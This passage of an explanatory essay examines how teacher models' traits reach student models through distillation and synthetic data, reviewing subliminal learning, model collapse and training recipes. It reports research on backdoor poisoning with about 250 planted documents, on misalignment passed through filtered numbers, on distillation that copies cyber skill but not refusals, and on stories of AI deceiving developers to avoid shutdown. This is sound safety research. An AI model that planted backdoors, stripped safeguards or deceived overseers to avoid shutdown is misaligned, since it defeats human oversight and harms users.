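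If the first claim is right, indirect selection, which arises when traits occur together, could be strong for capabilities. A developer might choose a teacher only for its programming ability, and the student would also become better at breaking into computers. Anthropic's report doesn't describe how the experiments were designed or how large the gains were, and the company has a commercial interest in discouraging others from copying its models.

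OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a note from 20 November 2026, describes an experiment on how much additional cyber capability a student gains when it can learn from its teacher's exact reasoning traces. OpenAI hides these traces from users and shows them summaries instead. Every training run started from the same pretrained student. In the baseline runs, the student learned from what users normally see, namely the final responses, the reasoning summaries and the teacher's interactions with tools. In the other runs, it learned from the exact traces. The tasks came from programming and defensive cybersecurity, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish press report.

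After fine-tuning, the student that had seen the exact traces usually did better on the cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then trained both students further by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. OKdiario reports that after this training the exact-trace student stayed ahead only at the highest amount of computation tested, and that the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the same result more favourably, reporting that the advantage persisted at higher "inference budgets", meaning the computation a model may spend while working on a problem.

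One possible reason is that exact traces teach a student to reason at length, which helps when it has room to finish but hurts when it doesn't. Later training reversed part of the effect of the teacher's data, so a student's traits right after distillation are a poor guide to its traits on release, at least for skills that reinforcement learning can reward directly.

OpenAI concluded that protecting the traces may limit the transfer of cyber capability. Neither press account gives the size of the gaps, and the conclusion supports a protection that OpenAI already includes with the models it sells. The reversal at lower computation fits that conclusion less well, so OpenAI had little reason to report the reversal unless it had observed it. Because both students learned from the same teacher, the difference between them measures only what exact traces add to ordinary outputs, not the teacher's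 total influence.

OpenAI agrees with Anthropic that a student can gain capabilities without the safeguards that govern their use. Some of these safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and others are checks on who may open an account. A student that trains on a model's outputs cannot inherit either kind, because neither is part of the model. The teacher's learned habit of refusing dangerous requests is also a safeguard, but a student could pick it up from examples like any other behaviour.

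Whether a student model learns to refuse as its teacher does depends largely on the examples. Someone who copies a model's programming skill sends it programming tasks, which draw few refusals, and will discard most of those to make the student useful. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces can improve a model's reasoning across many subjects while making it less safe, as one would expect if the traces demonstrate reasoning but seldom restraint. A company that wanted its next model to refuse as the last one did could include the old model's refusals in the training set.

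The claim that safeguards do not transfer thus applies to only one way of using a teacher, but it matters for selection because competitors would most likely use the market leader's outputs that way. If many developers train on a leading model's solutions to hard problems, their models would pick up the skill that made it successful but mostly not the caution it showed in other conversations, making them predictably less cautious than their teacher.

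### Traits that the data do not mention

Screening can remove only what someone knows how to recognise. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trait could pass through data that showed no recognisable sign of it. They gave a teacher model a *system prompt*, instructions placed before the conversation, telling it to love owls. The teacher then continued sequences of random-looking numbers, and a filter discarded any output that contained anything else. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining numbers, without showing it the owl instruction. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

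A fondness for owls is harmless, so Cloud and colleagues repeated the procedure with a teacher they had fine-tuned to write insecure computer code. Such training can make a model express hostile or harmful views on unrelated subjects. They also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the teacher's output. The student still gave *misaligned* answers, such as recommending violence, to nearly 10 per cent of open-ended questions, while the original model gave none. Filtered reasoning traces about school mathematics also passed on misalignment, and these look much more like the material developers use for distillation.

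The effect disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher influenced other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not Alibaba's Qwen2.5. This suggests that the numbers carry small statistical traces of the teacher's weights rather than a message about owls that any model could learn. Only a model with closely related weights will respond to these traces in the same way.

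A theorem in the same work explains why a common starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and the student begin with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step that reduces some loss, such as a measure of how rarely it names owls. This step changes the teacher's weights by D. For small changes, the two models' outputs on an input x then differ by J(x)D, where the matrix J(x) describes how the outputs respond to each weight. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between the outputs on any set of inputs, such as number sequences, its weights change in proportion to the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)D over those inputs. The scalar product of this change with D is proportional to the average of |J(x)D|², which is never negative. Because D is in the direction that reduces the teacher's loss fastest, the student's step cannot raise that loss, to a first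 approximation.

The argument fails for a student with different initial weights, because D need not correspond to anything useful in that student. Even when the student and teacher start from the same weights, the theorem guarantees only that the student does not move in the wrong direction. The movement can be zero. The proof also covers only one very small step, whereas fine-tuning takes many steps of ordinary size.

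### How fragile the hidden channel is

Later work indicates that the effect depends on details of the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the animal experiments, mainly on Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and a smaller version of Google's Gemma 3. The teacher produced 10,000 valid number sequences for each dataset, and most experiments used six separately generated datasets. To measure a student's preference, the researchers gave it 50 differently worded prompts, 100 times each, and counted how often the response contained the animal's name.

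*LoRA*, the method in the title, is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers than the model contains. It leaves a large matrix of weights W₀ unchanged and adds a correction, (α/r)BA, where B and A are thin matrices and α is a constant that the user sets. The *rank* r limits how complicated the correction can be. A 4,000 × 4,000 matrix has 16 million entries, but a correction of rank 8 has only 64,000 numbers to train.

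Nief and colleagues found that students picked up the teacher's hidden preference most strongly at intermediate ranks. The untrained Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its responses. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, the student mentioned them in 1 per cent of responses at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, while a preference for dolphins did not pass on at any rank. Cloud and colleagues had used only rank 8 for open models, so they missed several animals for which the preference does pass on at higher ranks. The effect vanished under full fine-tuning, which lets every weight change.

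Their explanation is that, at some ranks, the student matches the teacher's number habits through a change that also gives it the teacher's preference. With more freedom, it could presumably learn the number habits without the preference for wolves. This does not contradict the theorem, which puts no lower limit on the size of the effect. The theorem also does not strictly apply here, because these teachers got their preferences from a system prompt rather than from a small training step.

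The prompt accompanying the numbers mattered just as much. Qwen's default system prompt identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. When students trained with this prompt answered questions without one, about 11 to 13 per cent of their responses mentioned wolves at every rank. Nief and colleagues found the largest effect when they used a prompt naming ChatGPT in both training and testing, with 97.9 per cent of responses mentioning wolves at rank 8. When the test prompt named Qwen instead, the same students mentioned wolves in at most 1 per cent of responses. With a prompt made of nonsense sentences, students took over almost nothing from the teacher.

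Nief and colleagues also found that switching on the LoRA correction only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the hidden preference. Switching it on everywhere except at that word removed nearly all of it. The student appears to have learned something closer to a response to a cue than a general change in preference. Schrodi and colleagues (2025), whose work they build on, had found that the preference passes to the student through the positions in the training data where the teacher and the student would predict different tokens. It disappears when the student's training skips those positions.

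"Artifact" may be too strong a word for the whole phenomenon. The largest effects in the original work came through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which does not disclose its method, so they may not depend on LoRA. Nief and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and bands, and a tendency towards harmful answers might behave differently. A company that trains and releases a model with one fixed system prompt would also meet the condition that the two prompts match. But Nief and colleagues' results do rule out a general law by which any teacher's hidden traits reach any student. They found no effect in Llama 3.1, and the random choice of number sequences affected the outcome more than randomness in the training did.

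The need for a shared base is the most important restriction on selection. A company that repeatedly trains models from the same weights could pass hidden traits down its own lineage, and so could the many developers who start from one popular open model and use outputs from another version of it. A company that trains its own base on a rival's outputs should expect to get only the traits visible in the text, so selection through copying between companies would act on traits that developers can screen. Selection within a lineage might also carry hidden traits, but a single company usually has fewer teachers to choose from, which limits the selection differential where hidden inheritance is most plausible.

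### From small students to frontier models

Selection among teachers could most plausibly change reasoning skill and judgement, because students become more like their teachers in both and developers have reasons to choose teachers for them. Fine-tuning experiments are weak evidence of how strongly selection could change these traits in the largest models. Mixtral, the larger student in the judgement comparison, had the higher w on all three measures, so larger models are not obviously less influenced by their teachers, but two students are far too few to establish a trend.

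A strong student may learn a general procedure from reasoning traces, such as going back to check an earlier step, while a small, weak one may copy mainly the wordiness of the same traces. An experiment with a weak student would then overstate how much style students take over from their teachers and understate how much method they take over. A student's performance on subjects outside its training data also sometimes falls at first and recovers later, so a short experiment may end before the recovery and make the teacher seem to have done harm.

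A frontier developer does much more than fine-tune a finished model on 52,000 answers. It can use model-made text in pretraining, in post-training and in the rankings that guide both. This would make w larger than the experiments suggest, and the influences might reinforce each other. The developer also applies a great deal of reinforcement learning afterwards, which could make w smaller. In OpenAI's experiment, reinforcement learning was enough to change which student did better.

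The bypass argument also requires traits to last several generations, but the passive-inheritance and subliminal-learning experiments each followed only one step from teacher to student. With weights like those estimated for judgement, about 6 to 36 per cent of a trait's shift from its starting value would remain three generations after selection stopped.

In the passive-inheritance experiments, every fine-tuning example came from a teacher model, so human writing could counteract the teacher's influence only through what the student had learned earlier. Adding human-written answers to the same training set would counteract that influence directly, which should lower w by an amount that depends on the mixture.

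## Experiments: how far human text dilutes a teacher's influence

Researchers have trained students on many mixtures of human and model-made text, usually to learn whether the model-made text damages the student. The results fit badly with the simplest guess, which is that w equals the teacher's share of the tokens. If it did, a student trained on nine parts human text and one part model text would take a tenth of each trait from the teacher. Instead, a large share of model-made text sometimes changes little, and a tiny share sometimes changes a lot.

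### Model collapse and the data that prevent it

The best-known of these experiments followed successive generations of models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) described *model collapse*, a decline that occurs when each generation's output enters the next one's training set. The models first lose the rare parts of the original data. Later, their outputs vary little and barely resemble the original. The main cause is error that builds up because each generation learns from a finite sample.

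Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The tuned model then wrote a continuation for every 64-token block of those articles, and the continuations became the next generation's training text. The first tuned model had a *perplexity* of 34 on the original articles, which means it was about as unsure of each next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations trained on none of the original articles, but the damage was minor when each generation's training set included a random 10 per cent of the original data.

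The second set of runs also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the retained articles may not account for the whole difference. Human writing reached even the runs that kept no original training data, because every generation started from a pretrained model and the articles supplied the prompts.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers add to their old data instead of throwing it away. Starting with TinyStories, a set of very simple children's stories, they trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch in every generation. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the error on the original stories kept rising. When the new stories joined a growing pool that still contained the originals, the error stayed level or fell. In a control experiment, the training set grew just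 as fast but held only newly generated stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the benefit came from keeping the originals and not only from the amount of text.

But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so these language experiments contained no human corpus. Apparently, any fixed body of decent text can prevent collapse. Model-written text can still do harm when collapse is prevented. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that the last model in a series trained on accumulating data does worse than one trained purely on real data.

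Both sets of experiments measured the loss of quality and diversity in lineages whose teachers were not chosen for a trait. A favoured trait behaves differently, even when data accumulate. Suppose each batch's influence matches its share of the tokens, and every generation adds a batch of equal size to a pool that began with one human batch. If the pool's average trait is at distance d from the human value and the chosen teachers' batch is at d + S, adding that batch as the nth moves the average by S/n. The nth model's distance from the human value is therefore S(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which is 1.9S for the tenth model and 4.2S for the hundredth. This distance grows more and more slowly but has no upper limit.

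Random errors add up differently because they point in different directions, so it is their variances that add. The nth batch contributes in proportion to 1/n², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. This is why Gerstgrasser and colleagues could prove, for simple linear models, that the error stays bounded over any number of generations. Keeping the old data stops collapse, but it would only slow the growth of a trait that developers kept favouring.

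Lineages also mix. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) analysed several companies that each hold private human data and update their models on a blend of their original data and everyone's model outputs. In their linear model, a company's private data at first affect only its own model, but after a few updates they affect the others. Experiments with language models agreed with the theory. The models gained concepts that their own data lacked, and they risked becoming more alike on shared tasks. Some of what a student learns from its teacher therefore comes from human writing that the student's developer never had, although w counts all of it as the teacher's influence.

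### Large shares with small effects

For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral made the synthetic text by rewriting web pages in clear, encyclopaedic English, rewriting them as questions and answers, or writing new textbook chapters around keywords from the web. Kang and colleagues then measured how well the trained models predicted human text from a wide range of sources.

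With rewritten pages, a student trained on 67 per cent synthetic text did about as well as one trained on 33 per cent. The best share was around 30 per cent, and at large data budgets a mixture with one third rewritten text reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than web text alone. The share mattered more with the textbooks, where a 33 per cent mixture clearly beat a 67 per cent one and small models trained on little data did best with less than 5 per cent.

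A likely reason is that rewritten pages keep much of their human content, unlike a textbook chapter generated from a keyword, which has almost none. Doubling the share of rewritten pages therefore removes less human material than it appears to. The experiment also cannot give a value of w for flattery or caution, because two students could predict human text equally well and still differ in how they treat a user who is wrong.

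Kang and colleagues' study does give some information about S. They used versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters to rewrite text, and trained a small student on each version's output. The 8-billion version was a better source than the 3-billion one, but the 70-billion version was no better than the 8-billion one, and was consistently worse for encyclopaedic rewriting. A developer who needs a trillion tokens of reworded web pages has little reason to pay for the most capable model on the market, so selection for capability may be weak here whatever the value of w. The comparison used a single student size and mixtures with at most 20 per cent synthetic text, and all the study's experiments stopped after one generation.

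### Small shares with large effects

A few hundred documents can teach a model a behaviour if nothing else in the corpus competes with it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on corpora that included planted documents. These were meant to make the models produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. About 250 documents were enough for every model, while 100 did not work reliably at any size.

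For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. It was trained on more than twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest, yet the effect was about as strong. Halving or doubling the ordinary text for the two smaller sizes made no difference. Anthropic, which took part in the work, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour, and notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make models bypass their safety training than to make them produce gibberish. Gilestro treats the result as another case of his rule that the number of samples matters, not their share of the training data.

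Simple arithmetic on contexts explains most of it. A student that fits its training mixture perfectly will respond in any given situation as its sources do, weighted by how often each source contains that situation. Let model-made documents be a share s of the corpus. If the situation occurs in a fraction a of the model-made documents and a fraction h of the human ones, the model-made text has a weight of

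sa / (sa + (1 − s)h)

in that situation. Suppose model-made text is 1 per cent of the corpus. If one in ten of its documents shows a computer program advising a user, and one in 10,000 human documents does, the weight for that kind of advice is 91 per cent. For a situation that is equally common in both sources, it is 1 per cent.

In Souly and colleagues' experiment, h was practically zero because ordinary documents almost never contained the phrase, so adding more of them did not dilute its effect. For a teacher's readiness to praise a bad business plan, h would be larger, because people have written a great deal of relevant praise and criticism. The formula is still incomplete. It implies that 100 documents should have worked as well as 250, but they did not, so a model evidently needs to see a pattern some minimum number of times before learning it.

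Dilution is more orderly when other text competes directly with the teacher's. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tested this with the number sequences that can pass on a teacher's hidden fondness for an animal. It replaced a varying fraction of the 10,000 training examples with random numbers, or with numbers from a teacher without that fondness. The student's preference for the animal increased with the fraction of examples from the biased teacher. Because the total stayed at 10,000, the number of biased examples and their share changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

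### Documents about how AI systems behave

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested a trait much closer to those in the bypass argument. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text in a stage called *midtraining*. Two of the models also received synthetic news articles, stories, lectures and textbook chapters in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the tokens. In one model's documents, the AI acts as its developers would want. In the other's, it misbehaves, for example by deceiving them to avoid being shut down. A third model received no synthetic documents, and a fourth trained on a corpus from which a word filter had removed most text about AI.

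The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with one acceptable and one misaligned action. Some scenarios came from articles and interviews, and the synthetic documents covered similar situations. The others came from textbooks, and Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for them. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any post-training.

| Training text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
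|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45 | 40 |
| Corpus without most text about AI | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary corpus plus documents on misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary corpus plus documents on well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

The filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text. Replacing all the flagged text changed the result on the article scenarios by 14 points, while adding 1 per cent of documents about well-behaved AI changed it by 36 points.

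We can make a rough estimate of w from the last two rows by treating the two sets of documents as teachers, one that always takes the misaligned action and one that never does. The teachers then differ by 100 points, and the students differ by 42 on the article scenarios and 34 on the textbook ones, so w is about 0.42 and 0.34, with the documents making up 1 per cent of the tokens. The two sets had very unequal effects, which a single value of w does not show. On the article scenarios, the documents about good behaviour moved the model 80 per cent of the way from its ordinary score to zero, whereas the documents about bad behaviour moved it only 11 per cent of the way to 100. Perhaps the documents about bad behaviour added little because the web already contains many stories of AI systems that turn on their makers.

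These figures probably overstate what a teacher's own character would do. About six models wrote the documents, and Tice and colleagues told them which action to depict, so the students learned the behavior the researchers chose, not the writers' own dispositions. A teacher that behaves well slightly more often than its rivals would give a much less consistent signal. The scenarios are also simple two-way choices, and pretraining was too expensive for the researchers to repeat the runs and see how much the scores vary by chance.

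### Whether later training overrides earlier training

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million sample conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When a system prompt then instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on the ordinary corpus. The gap was 25 percentage points, down from 36 before post-training, although the two tests used different prompts.

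The model trained on text about misaligned AI ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. If so, the next stage might reverse a bad trait that reached the corpus from a popular teacher, rather than just weaken it, and selection could not then accumulate the trait in the way the flattery illustration assumes.

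Timing also mattered, as synthetic documents evidently have much more influence late in training than early. Some models received them only in an extra stage that made up the last 1 per cent of training before post-training. This stage used 500 million synthetic tokens, less than 0.1 per cent of all the tokens the models had been trained on. After post-training, these models made misaligned choices 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for models that had received eleven times as many synthetic tokens spread throughout training.

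This post-training did not include the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use to teach reasoning, and the evidence conflicts on whether improvements last through it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews several 2026 experiments that trained models on synthetic documents between pretraining and post-training. In one, the improvement from the documents lasted through reinforcement learning. In another, it mostly disappeared when the models learned to reason, and in a third it was weaker when the models had to resist active pressure.

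Further training can undo fine-tuning. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *elasticity* for a fine-tuned model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour. The paper compares a model's training datasets to springs joined end to end. A pull stretches a weak spring more than a stiff one, and similarly a small amount of new training worsens the model's fit to a small dataset more than its fit to a large one. Pretraining text outweighs fine-tuning text by several orders of magnitude, so the fine-tuned behaviour should be lost first.

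To test this, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, or of favourable film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the first kind of example scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster during the second round and ended up lower. The initial fall was steeper in larger models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in models pretrained on more text (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens). The second round taught the opposite behaviour directly, rather than only allowing the models to drift back to their earlier behaviour.

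Ji and colleagues also saved versions of a model at three points during fine-tuning and trained each version on another's answers. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower training error than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though in one the errors were 0.1719 and 0.1721. The two directions use different target texts, and an earlier version's answers may simply be easier to predict. The experiments are suggestive but don't establish the spring law, and they didn't cover all of pretraining and alignment for any model.

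Other work broadly agrees. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies in which post-training had more difficulty removing behaviour learned in pretraining than the reverse. It also cites evidence that reinforcement learning favours the rewarded solutions closest to the model's starting behaviour. However, introducing safety data earlier is not always better. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tested how much of their safety models kept after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics. With ordinary sampling of answers, models did best when safety data was introduced about a fifth of the way through pretraining, but with a different way of generating answers, they did best when it was included from the start.

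Some developers may want to use this durability. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes adding first-person reflections on values, based on a constitution, to about 10 per cent of pretraining documents, so that the desired character develops before post-training begins. People would write the constitution, but if a company had its previous model write the millions of reflections, the new model would also learn the previous model's interpretation of those values, in the part of training that is hardest to undo.

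### The influence weight at each stage

Token counts aren't directly comparable across training stages. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), researchers put similar material about compassion for animals into documents and into questions with answers. The model trained on the documents learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens, 27 times as many as the model trained on questions and answers. That model learned from 0.19 million because instruction training normally counts only the assistant's replies.

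In pretraining, w can stay low for facts and subjects even when reworded web pages make up a third of the corpus or more, but the effect of these pages on a chatbot's manner is unknown. Text that portrays AI systems can reach a w of 0.3 or 0.4 on the conduct it portrays with 1 per cent of the tokens, and with far fewer if it comes late in training. Post-training gives a teacher the most direct control per token, but its effects are also the easiest for later training to erase. The estimates of 0.4 to 0.7 for inherited judgement came from fine-tuning of this kind, with no human answers in the data. Reinforcement learning may use no text from a teacher. In that case, a teacher can influence the model only by scoring its answers or through the starting model that the training stays close to.

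The teacher's influence also compounds across stages. If the same teacher has weight w₁ in pretraining and w₂ in post-training, the human corpus determines only (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂) of the trait. With illustrative weights of 0.4 and 0.5, that is 0.3, so the teacher's total weight is 0.7 and the trait in the flattery illustration settles at 2.3S. Pretraining alone would give 0.7S, and post-training alone would give S. If people wrote the post-training answers instead, at the same weight of 0.5, the teacher's total weight would fall to 0.2 and the trait would settle at 0.25S, with the same pretraining mixture.

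## Published training recipes: how much text comes from models

Developers no longer depend on people to write most post-training answers. In June 2024 the chip company NVIDIA published the recipe for its model Nemotron-4 340B, which included data for *alignment*, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Models produced more than 98 per cent of that data, and people contributed about 20,000 examples. Gilestro also gives a figure of over 98 per cent for the alignment pipelines that developers have documented.

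A percentage like this counts a reworded encyclopaedia article the same as a piece of personal advice, and it leaves out teacher models that supply only probabilities or scores.

### What a teacher adds to one passage

Suppose a web corpus contains this invented comment: "The council banned hosepipes in August 1995 because the reservoir was down to a third. Half our street went on watering after dark. Fair enough, I say. The water company was losing more than that through its own leaks."

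A developer can have a model rewrite the comment in encyclopaedic English: "In August 1995, the council introduced a hosepipe ban after the reservoir fell to a third of its capacity. Some residents continued to water their gardens at night, citing leaks in the water company's pipes." The rewrite keeps the date, the ban and the water level, but it changes "half our street" to "some residents" and turns the writer's own approval into an excuse the residents give.

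A model can also answer a question that a person wrote, such as "My neighbour is watering her lawn during the ban. Should I report her?" The teacher chooses whether to recommend a friendly word or a call to the council, and how firmly. If the developer asks only for a conversation about a dispute between neighbours, the teacher writes the question too, so its tendencies also affect what the student learns to expect from users.

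When a student copies a teacher's probabilities, the human-written comment can stay unchanged. Suppose people follow a sentence like the one about watering after dark with "Fair" 20 per cent of the time, but the teacher gives that word a probability of only 2 per cent. A student that copies the teacher perfectly will also give it 2 per cent, even though people wrote every word it trained on.

Finally, the student can write its own answer and have the teacher grade it. In *on-policy distillation*, the teacher writes none of the text but grades every token with the score log p − log q, where p is the teacher's probability for that token and q is the student's. If the student begins "You should report" and gave "report" a probability of 50 per cent where the teacher would have given 5, the score is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely. If the teacher would have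 given it 60 per cent, the score is about +0.2.

### Pretraining: rewritten pages

Developers rewrite human documents mainly because a model learns more from several versions of a text than from repeated copies of one. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model often could not answer questions about a piece of knowledge, even after seeing it 100 times in the same words. It could answer them when the researchers reworded the knowledge in varied forms. Moonshot AI found something similar for its Kimi K2 model in 2025. A test version answered 23.8 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly after ten passes over the original texts, and 28.9 per cent after one pass over ten rewritten versions.

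*Physics of Language Models* also cites an NVIDIA comparison of 8-billion-parameter models, each trained on 1 trillion tokens. The model trained on a corpus that included rewritten pages averaged 60.1 on ten tests, while those trained on two collections of filtered web pages averaged 57.0 and 53.2. The corpora also differ in filtering, so rewriting may not explain the whole gap, but the scores still give developers a good reason to choose the corpus with rewritten pages.

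*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest documented efforts to generate training text with models. The team generated over 8 trillion tokens, including about 6.5 trillion of reworded web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 800 billion of computer code. Their largest model trained on 17 trillion tokens. If that training used all the generated text once, models wrote nearly half of the corpus.

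NVIDIA pretrained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a much larger model, on 20 trillion tokens of text. Web material made up about 49 per cent of the first 15 trillion and 38 per cent of the last 5 trillion, or roughly 9 trillion tokens. These figures combine filtered human pages with synthetic versions, so they don't measure the synthetic share. Microsoft reported in December 2024 that text newly written by models made up 40 per cent of Phi-4's pretraining mixture, and rewritten web pages another 15 per cent.

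DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has been more cautious. It filtered mass-produced and templated web pages out of the corpus for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which exceeds 32 trillion tokens, to reduce the risk of model collapse. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) continues to exclude low-value model-generated text. This filtering removes text that nobody chose as training data and that would weaken the influence of human writing. DeepSeek still uses synthetic data, since it added "agentic" data (material on carrying out tasks with software tools) in midtraining and relied heavily on teacher models later.

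Developers can generate far more text than they use. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA produced 2.83 trillion tokens of text in 22 Indian languages by machine translation, mostly with Google's Gemma 4. But the larger of the two models trained on only about 10 billion tokens of Indian-language text at that stage, and some of those came from people. So at most 0.4 per cent of the translations could have affected it. NVIDIA released the rest for other developers to use.

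Gemma 4 also scored the translations from 0 to 100, and NVIDIA discarded or rewrote any that scored below 75. NVIDIA notes that a model may favour its own translations when judging. A person could spot a wrong fact by comparing the translation with its English source, but if the model slightly preferred formal phrasing, it would neither avoid it when translating nor mark it down when judging.

### Pretraining: copied probabilities

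Google trained Gemma 3 (March 2025) to match the next-token probabilities of an unnamed teacher model, using a sample of 256 tokens at each position. Mistral released its small Ministral 3 models in December 2025 and published a technical report on them in January 2026. It made them by trimming Mistral Small 3.1, keeping some of its weights, and then training the smaller versions to match its probabilities.

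NVIDIA did the same kind of training for the Nemotron 3.5 models. Each student trained for 1 trillion tokens on the probabilities of the next larger Nemotron 3 model. The recipe for the smaller student, Lightning, includes something close to an explicit influence weight. NVIDIA weighted the teacher's probabilities at 0.9 and the token that actually came next in the text at 0.1, which helped the student learn rare tokens. A student that fits this target perfectly will give each token a probability of 0.9 times the teacher's probability plus 0.1 times the token's frequency in the text. In the hosepipe comment, the teacher's probability for "Fair" is 2 per cent and human writers use it 20 per cent of the time, so the student's probability would be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20, or 3.8 per cent.

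For next-word prediction, then, w is 0.9 in this stage. But selection can do very little here, because NVIDIA used the next larger model in its own family as the teacher. The teacher was also a *base model*, one that has been through pretraining but not post-training. It had not yet learned a chatbot's manner, so its predictions should be closer to the corpus than a finished chatbot's. Lightning's starting weights also already contained what an earlier model had learned from human text. So although w is very high, S is probably near zero for most traits.

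### Human writing inside synthetic text

One objection to the bypass argument is that synthetic data still derive from the human corpus. Models reword human pages and answer human questions, and all their knowledge comes from human writing, so a student model trained on their text learns indirectly from people.

For facts and topics, the objection is largely right. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) presents 486 billion tokens of rephrased web text and reports that rephrasing preserves the source's distribution of content. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs, is a more extreme case. PleIAs used models to turn 58,698 Wikipedia articles into a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens. The source passages total about 80 million tokens, so the models wrote roughly 1,000 tokens for every human one. PleIAs trained its Baguettotron models entirely on this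 corpus, without separate post-training.

The Wikipedia articles still largely determined what these models knew, even after a thousandfold expansion with model-written text. Baguettotron recalled the facts in its source articles better than comparable open models, but it fell well behind on some tests where broad knowledge of the web helps.

PleIAs had models write text that addresses a user, admits uncertainty and works through problems aloud, which encyclopaedia articles do not do. One model, built on Google's Gemma 3, wrote the questions. Another, trained on examples from a leading model that PleIAs does not name, wrote the answers and reasoning traces.

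PleIAs then retrained a 600-million-parameter Baguettotron on the same questions and answers without the reasoning traces. Its recall of facts fell by only 0.5 points on average, but its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 9.1 points. Its score on questions where sources conflict rose by 3.9 points. This was a single comparison on a small model, but it fits the expectation that a model learns facts mostly from the human source and learns how to handle them from the text that models added.

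The developer also influences the text. PleIAs, not Wikipedia or the teacher, specified that a fifth of the questions should lead to a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, because a student that sees only confident answers learns to always answer. NVIDIA similarly had models write safety answers for Nemotron 3 Ultra according to a response policy assigned to each prompt. Such instructions can return a trait to the developer's preferred value in every generation, much as the human corpus does in the flattery illustration, but only if the developer has thought to specify that trait.

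Even a teacher that learned from human writing can pass on habits that its post-training strengthened. Suppose a teacher learned from human text to praise 20 per cent of bad business plans, and post-training raised the figure to 40. Its answers would contain much human knowledge about business, but also the extra praise. A large rewriting project could also reduce variety. If one model rewords millions of pages in the same even tone, the facts remain, but the student sees fewer of the human writing styles it might otherwise have learned.

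### Fine-tuning: a different teacher for each task

In 2024 Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 mainly on the model's own answers, including more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples. Meta found that training the largest version on its own code did not improve it unless a program first checked that the code worked.

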